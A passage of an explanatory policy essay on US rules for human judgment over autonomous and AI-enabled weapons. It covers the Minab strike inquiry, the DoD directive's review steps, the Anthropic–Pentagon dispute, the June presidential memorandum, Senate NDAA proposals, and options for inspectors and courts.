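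The Pentagon has been slow to publish its findings. Investigators sent their results to Central Command in April, but by early July the Pentagon had not requested a standard intelligence review, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. An official attributed the delay to the need to examine failures going back years. In October, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon advisers had told staff the report would be withheld until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). No official version seems to have been published by the start of December.

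According to *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026), a UN fact-finding mission published a report concluding that the strike may have been a war crime. This is a finding by independent investigators, not a verdict. Human Rights Watch made a narrower allegation in *Iran* (2026), that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

On September 16, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing appears to be *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that studies human rights but can't write legislation. The commission's witnesses came from Amnesty International,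 Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and other research institutions. Their testimony is expert opinion, not an official finding about Minab.

The Minab strike is only indirect evidence about the directive. The directive does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapons, so its sentence on human judgment applies to the missiles but probably not to software that recommends targets for them. The missiles were Tomahawks, which fly to targets that people have chosen, so the strike would also have complied with a rule requiring a person to select or approve every target. According to Lawfare, the main problem is the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not it includes AI.

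A requirement for sufficiently recent information fits the reported failure better. The military already expected officers to verify old data, but they could apparently skip this when they were in a hurry. Under a fixed rule, the software would refuse to forward a target last verified longer ago than a set limit. That would delay some urgent strikes, and emergency exceptions could become routine in a war with thousands of targets, but the rule would at least force someone to record a reason for each exception.

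### Errors without automation

People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos recalls one from August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

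Ramos does not say how many minutes he had, but he had air support, radios and experienced soldiers he trusted, and all the reports agreed. He thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining sensor data and flagging contradictions, but he opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat. He argues that software compares patterns, while a soldier can consider what a child crouching by a road is probably doing. He is more open to autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

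His story supports only part of this. It is good evidence that an attentive, well-trained person can be wrong and that a machine might help, but it does not show that a person would make fewer mistakes than a machine, because no machine faced the same decision. His case for human judgment is stronger on responsibility, because he told his commander at once that the decision had been his, and nobody had to work out which database, programmer or operator had caused the error.

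In some cases, a person's doubt has also prevented a disaster. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the warning false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. No rule had told him how many missiles made a warning credible, so his decision is good evidence for leaving people room to judge, though weaker evidence that most people would use that room as he did.

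Almost none of these cases involved a weapon that chose its own target without supervision. Aegis and Patriot had crews at the controls, and Lavender and Maven offered recommendations. The record of the September hearing does include an August 2026 New York Times article about a drone, guided entirely by AI, that killed three Ukrainians. One such incident can't show how often autonomous weapons make mistakes, or whether they make more than soldiers do.

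The evidence about approval applies poorly to autonomous weapons, because nobody approves the individual strike. The evidence about information is more relevant, because a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon relies on beliefs about the area, just as the officers who approved the Minab target relied on a database entry. If those beliefs are out of date, the weapon may work as designed and still hit a school. Limits on time and area reduce how much can change after launch, but they can't correct beliefs that were already wrong when the commander decided to use the weapon.

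## Who decides what is appropriate, and who can check

Officers who rely on outdated information may sincerely believe that enough human judgment went into an attack. For American forces, whether they are right depends on what "appropriate" means in the directive. The directive does not define the word, so the people who apply it, almost all of whom work for the Department of Defense, decide what it means. For a single weapon, they may include an engineer, a lawyer, several senior officials and, years later, the captain of a ship.

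### A new munition and its reviewers

Suppose the Navy wants a loitering munition that searches a square of open sea for half an hour and attacks any air-defense radar of a certain type. No operator picks the specific target, so the munition is an autonomous weapon. Under the Department of Defense directive, it normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

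The Navy is the first to decide how much human judgment is enough. Its engineers and officers choose who will set the search area, what that person will know about nearby shipping and what the launch screen will show. Navy lawyers start the weapons review and coordinate it with the department's general counsel. The review has to cover American and international law.

Then the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. They must verify seven things, the first being that the design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. They also check the limits on time and area, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the test plans and the preliminary legal review. Any of the three can block the munition by refusing approval.

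Next, testers try the munition under realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, for example by setting out decoy radars. They look for unanticipated behavior and check that the munition keeps to the directive's limits on time and area. These tests can have clear results, because testers can see whether the munition stayed inside its assigned area.

For the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official on the panel. By then, the Navy must have demonstrated, with the real equipment, training and tactics, that people can exercise appropriate judgment. The lawyers must have finished their review, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the munition quickly if it doesn't behave as intended. If the Navy later wants to use the munition in busy harbors, and that use differs substantially from what the officials approved,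 the munition has to go through both reviews again.

| Step | Who decides | Question about human judgment | Record the directive requires of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The military service | Does the design leave room for it? | None specified |
| Review before development | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | Does the design include what people need to exercise it? | None specified |
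| Review before fielding | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | Has the service demonstrated that people can exercise it? | None specified |
| Training | The military service | Can trained operators exercise it? | A certification |
| Use | Commanders and operators | Are they using the weapon with appropriate care? | None specified |

The directive does not require the senior officials to write down why they thought the level of human judgment was high enough, though the reviews probably produce a lot of paperwork under other department rules. Three officials could approve a munition for three different reasons, and the next panel would have no agreed reading of "appropriate levels of human judgment" to follow.

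The directive is more exacting on related points. The research under secretary must oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and must work with the chief AI officer on "concrete, testable requirements" for the department's AI ethical principles. Under the first of those principles, personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". This task presupposes that officials can turn almost the same phrase into something a tester can check.

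### Exemptions and the urgent waiver

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or bases against sudden or massed attack, and engage only equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and engage only equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as radar jammers

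These weapons must still meet the directive's other rules, including testing, legal review and the requirement on human judgment. But none of the senior officials has to confirm that the level of judgment is appropriate before the weapons reach the field.

The exemptions depend more on how the service intends people to use a weapon than on what the weapon could do. If the Navy says an operator will always assign the munition a particular flotilla, the munition counts as semi-autonomous, even if its software could search for any radar. The department's acquisition rules must require the service to document such a decision. A working group of department employees can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if the service asks. Regional commanders must make sure nobody uses the munition in an autonomous mode without approval.

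In cases of "urgent military need", the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver covers only the reviews, so the weapon must still allow appropriate human judgment. The service that wants the weapon would then be largely responsible for deciding whether it does.

### What Congress already receives

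Congress has added three reporting duties since 2023. Under one, the secretary of defense must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under another, the secretary must report every year until the end of 2029 on which autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed. These annual reports may have a classified annex, according to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws.

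The third duty, from the defense act for fiscal 2026, covers waivers. Within 30 days of granting one, the department must describe the weapon, give its reasons and state how long it expects the waiver to last, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The same section added legal reviews to the annual report. Lawfare expects this addition to give Congress a view of the department's legal analysis.

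Under these duties, a few committees learn a good deal, but mostly after the decision. A waiver notice could arrive four weeks after forces started using the weapon, and a short campaign might be over by then. If officials report that they found the level of judgment appropriate, members can disagree, hold a hearing or cut funds. But they can't easily show that the officials misapplied the directive, because it contains no test for whether a level of judgment is appropriate.

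### Anthropic, OpenAI and "any lawful use"

In early 2026 Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, tried to limit how its model Claude could be used. Its terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in a January 9 memorandum on AI strategy that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused to give up its two exceptions.

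Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement on February 26. He wrote that today's most advanced AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human in the loop. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and said the company had offered to work with the department to make them reliable. He also accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangered soldiers and civilians.

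Earlier the same day, Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, had written on X that the department did not want to build autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. Since neither side wanted such weapons then, the dispute was mainly about who would have the final say if the Pentagon later changed its mind.

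On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of military systems. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. The lawsuits concern how the government treated a supplier, so the courts can decide them without ruling on how much human judgment a weapon needs.

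OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the night of February 27 and published excerpts. The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also cites the 2023 directive's testing requirements. OpenAI argued that existing law and policy, together with technical safeguards, protected against misuse. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on weapons, with its own safety software and security-cleared staff involved. The company also said the contract referred to the rules as they then stood, so a later change in policy would not loosen it.

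The clause on autonomous weapons may forbid very little if read literally, because the directive does not require human control after launch. A court might read "human control" more broadly, but the Pentagon would still be the main interpreter of its own policy. The cloud restriction is easier to check, because OpenAI can see where its software runs. But the restriction would not stop a cloud model from sending targets to a drone over a working data link.

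The Pentagon was right that private suppliers make poor regulators of war. Voters can't remove them, each could set different limits, and people could die if a company withdrew its software during a battle. But Anthropic knew its model's weaknesses better than most buyers could, and it had reason to doubt that an undefined policy that the customer could rewrite would protect anyone. Congress could address both concerns by publicly setting one limit for all suppliers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or their reliability.

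### The June order on military AI

President Trump's memorandum of June 5 largely settled, in the Pentagon's favor, whether suppliers can restrict military use of their AI. It orders national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says this provision is largely considered a response to the fight with Anthropic.

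The White House's reasons were that earlier governments had slowed the adoption of AI with bureaucracy and become dangerously dependent on single vendors, while competitors built autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. The memorandum leaves accountability with commanders and agency heads. The chain of command, which runs up to an elected president, is a real form of accountability, but everyone in it below the president answers to someone who may want the weapon in service quickly.

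Critics said the memorandum's safeguards were weak. EPIC, a privacy group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives "lip service" to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal (2026) pointed out that it calls for "rigorous oversight" without specifying who would carry it out, and quoted Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, as saying that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems".

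The order could make the directive stricter because it requires the updated version to be consistent with the memorandum's policy, under which agencies must assure that the AI they adopt is "controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The Navy's munition might not meet that definition if it keeps radio silence after launch. The department could answer that engineers monitor the munition's results and correct its software between missions. Whether correction must be possible during a mission or only between missions would affect autonomous weapons more than the word "appropriate" does.

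If Hegseth signed a revised directive by the September 3 deadline, the law required him to notify the defense committees by early October, so some members of Congress may know more than the public. Annual reviews would then let the department change the meaning or wording of "appropriate." Like most presidential orders, it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

### Kelly's amendment and the Senate committee's rules

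In June the Senate Armed Services Committee responded by adding provisions on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. The provisions largely follow the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill's official title mentions "maximizing autonomy" before it mentions review, and the committee likewise urged the department to use more of the technology.

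Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, contributed the phrase "ultimate human responsibility" through an amendment to the defense bill. The amendment would require the department to design and use these systems so that commanders and operators can exercise that responsibility over the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report that it would effectively override Trump's order by blocking the removal of people from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. That probably overstates the amendment's effect. A commander who launches a munition and accepts the blame for whatever it hits could be said to exercise ultimate responsibility, even with no way to stop the munition after launch. Kelly voted against the whole bill, citing its cost and the president's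 conduct of the Iran war.

The detailed requirements would do more. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's text requires that covered systems:

- let human operators supervise them
- include methods for intervention or termination
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
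- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

The directive permits autonomous weapons that nobody supervises after launch, but the committee's text, read literally, would prohibit them. A self-destruct timer doesn't let anyone supervise the weapon, though the Navy might argue that it counts as a method of termination. In Geneva, American delegates resisted a general requirement that people be able to deactivate weapons in a timely manner. The committee's list is closer to the minimum that other governments wanted there.

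Record-keeping would also affect design. A munition that destroys itself on impact destroys its data too unless it transmits the data first, and transmitting can reveal its position. The Navy would have to decide how much secrecy to give up for a usable record.

According to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026), the committee described its provisions as "specifying standards for human judgment", though they mostly specify features that support judgment. The main prohibition bars the use of AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The department would still interpret those words, but it could no longer delete them or abolish the senior reviews on its own,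 because the bill would make both part of federal law. The bill would also bar these technologies from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

By December 8, Congress had not enacted any of these rules. On July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to open debate on its bill, short of the 60 it needed, as LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records. The House passed a separate version on July 22. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both bills, but its announcement gave no details about autonomous weapons. The House released its own version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two still differed. The committee's June rules will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the text that both chambers pass and the president signs.

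### Expertise and secrecy

Internal review has advantages. Reviewers of the Navy's munition need to know how often its sensor mistakes a merchant ship's radar for a military one, and how jamming affects the sensor. An enemy with the same information could build a better decoy. Reviewers inside the department can see the classified test results, question the engineers and demand changes before the munition endangers anyone.

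Two of the officials who review autonomous weapons are also not independent of the people they check, however scrupulous they may be. The under secretary for research sets priorities for work on these weapons and then helps decide whether a new one may enter development. The under secretary for acquisition runs the office that oversees buying them.

Secrecy is a good reason to withhold a weapon's test results, but a weaker reason to leave "appropriate" undefined. The department could announce that it will approve an autonomous weapon only if a named person sets the search area and has checked recent information about civilians there. This announcement would tell an enemy nothing about the munition's range or sensors. Outsiders would know for the first time what the department had promised, though they would still have to take its word that it followed the rule.

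### Published criteria, reports, inspectors and courts

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed one such criterion in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). The group asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. Compliance would be easy to check from computer logs of how long operators had to decide. But five seconds per decision allows 720 approvals an hour, four times the rate that Israeli sources described in Gaza, so the rule would prevent the fastest rubber-stamping but miss much of the rest. A criterion specifying what people must examine would be harder to check but closer to the meaning of "judgment".

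Reports are cheaper and can stay classified. Their main weakness is that the department chooses what goes in them. The Senate committee's proposed repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses would reduce that problem if units had to file every incident. The directive counts human error and poor interaction between people and machines as causes of failure, so a pattern of operators approving bad targets could show up in the repository even if nobody had defined appropriate judgment. But units might stop reporting near misses if they expected punishment.

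Inspectors with security clearances could look at the raw records. The Pentagon has an inspector general, and the Government Accountability Office audits the department for Congress. Suppose the Navy has launched 1,000 munitions and in 10 percent of cases nobody checked for civilian shipping. An inspector who examined 20 launches at random would find at least one such case with a probability of

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

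or about 88 percent. A small sample can therefore expose a common failure without revealing much about the weapon. The method works only if the Navy keeps logs and the inspector knows what counts as a failure. If the only question is whether the level of judgment was "appropriate", the Navy can defend all 20 launches.

Inspectors also need independence and staff. The secretary of defense can stop some of the inspector general's investigations on national security grounds, though Congress must receive the reasons. The Senate bill would give much of the testing work to the department's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two thirds.

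Courts are the most independent check but also the hardest to get access to. American judges usually refuse to review military targeting. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a suit by the owners of a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant that American missiles had destroyed in 1998. The court considered the choice of target a political question. A court-martial can try a soldier for a war crime or for disobeying an order, but it would judge that soldier's conduct and might never consider whether three officials in Washington had approved a poor design. Even if a statute defined appropriate judgment, most victims could not sue unless Congress also gave them that right.

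Foreign governments have even less access. The CCW has no inspectors, and states normally keep their weapons reviews secret from rivals and often from allies. If the United States published the criteria its reviewers use, other governments still could not confirm that a particular munition met them. But they could compare the criteria with their own and ask American delegates to explain any difference, which they can hardly do with just the word "appropriate".
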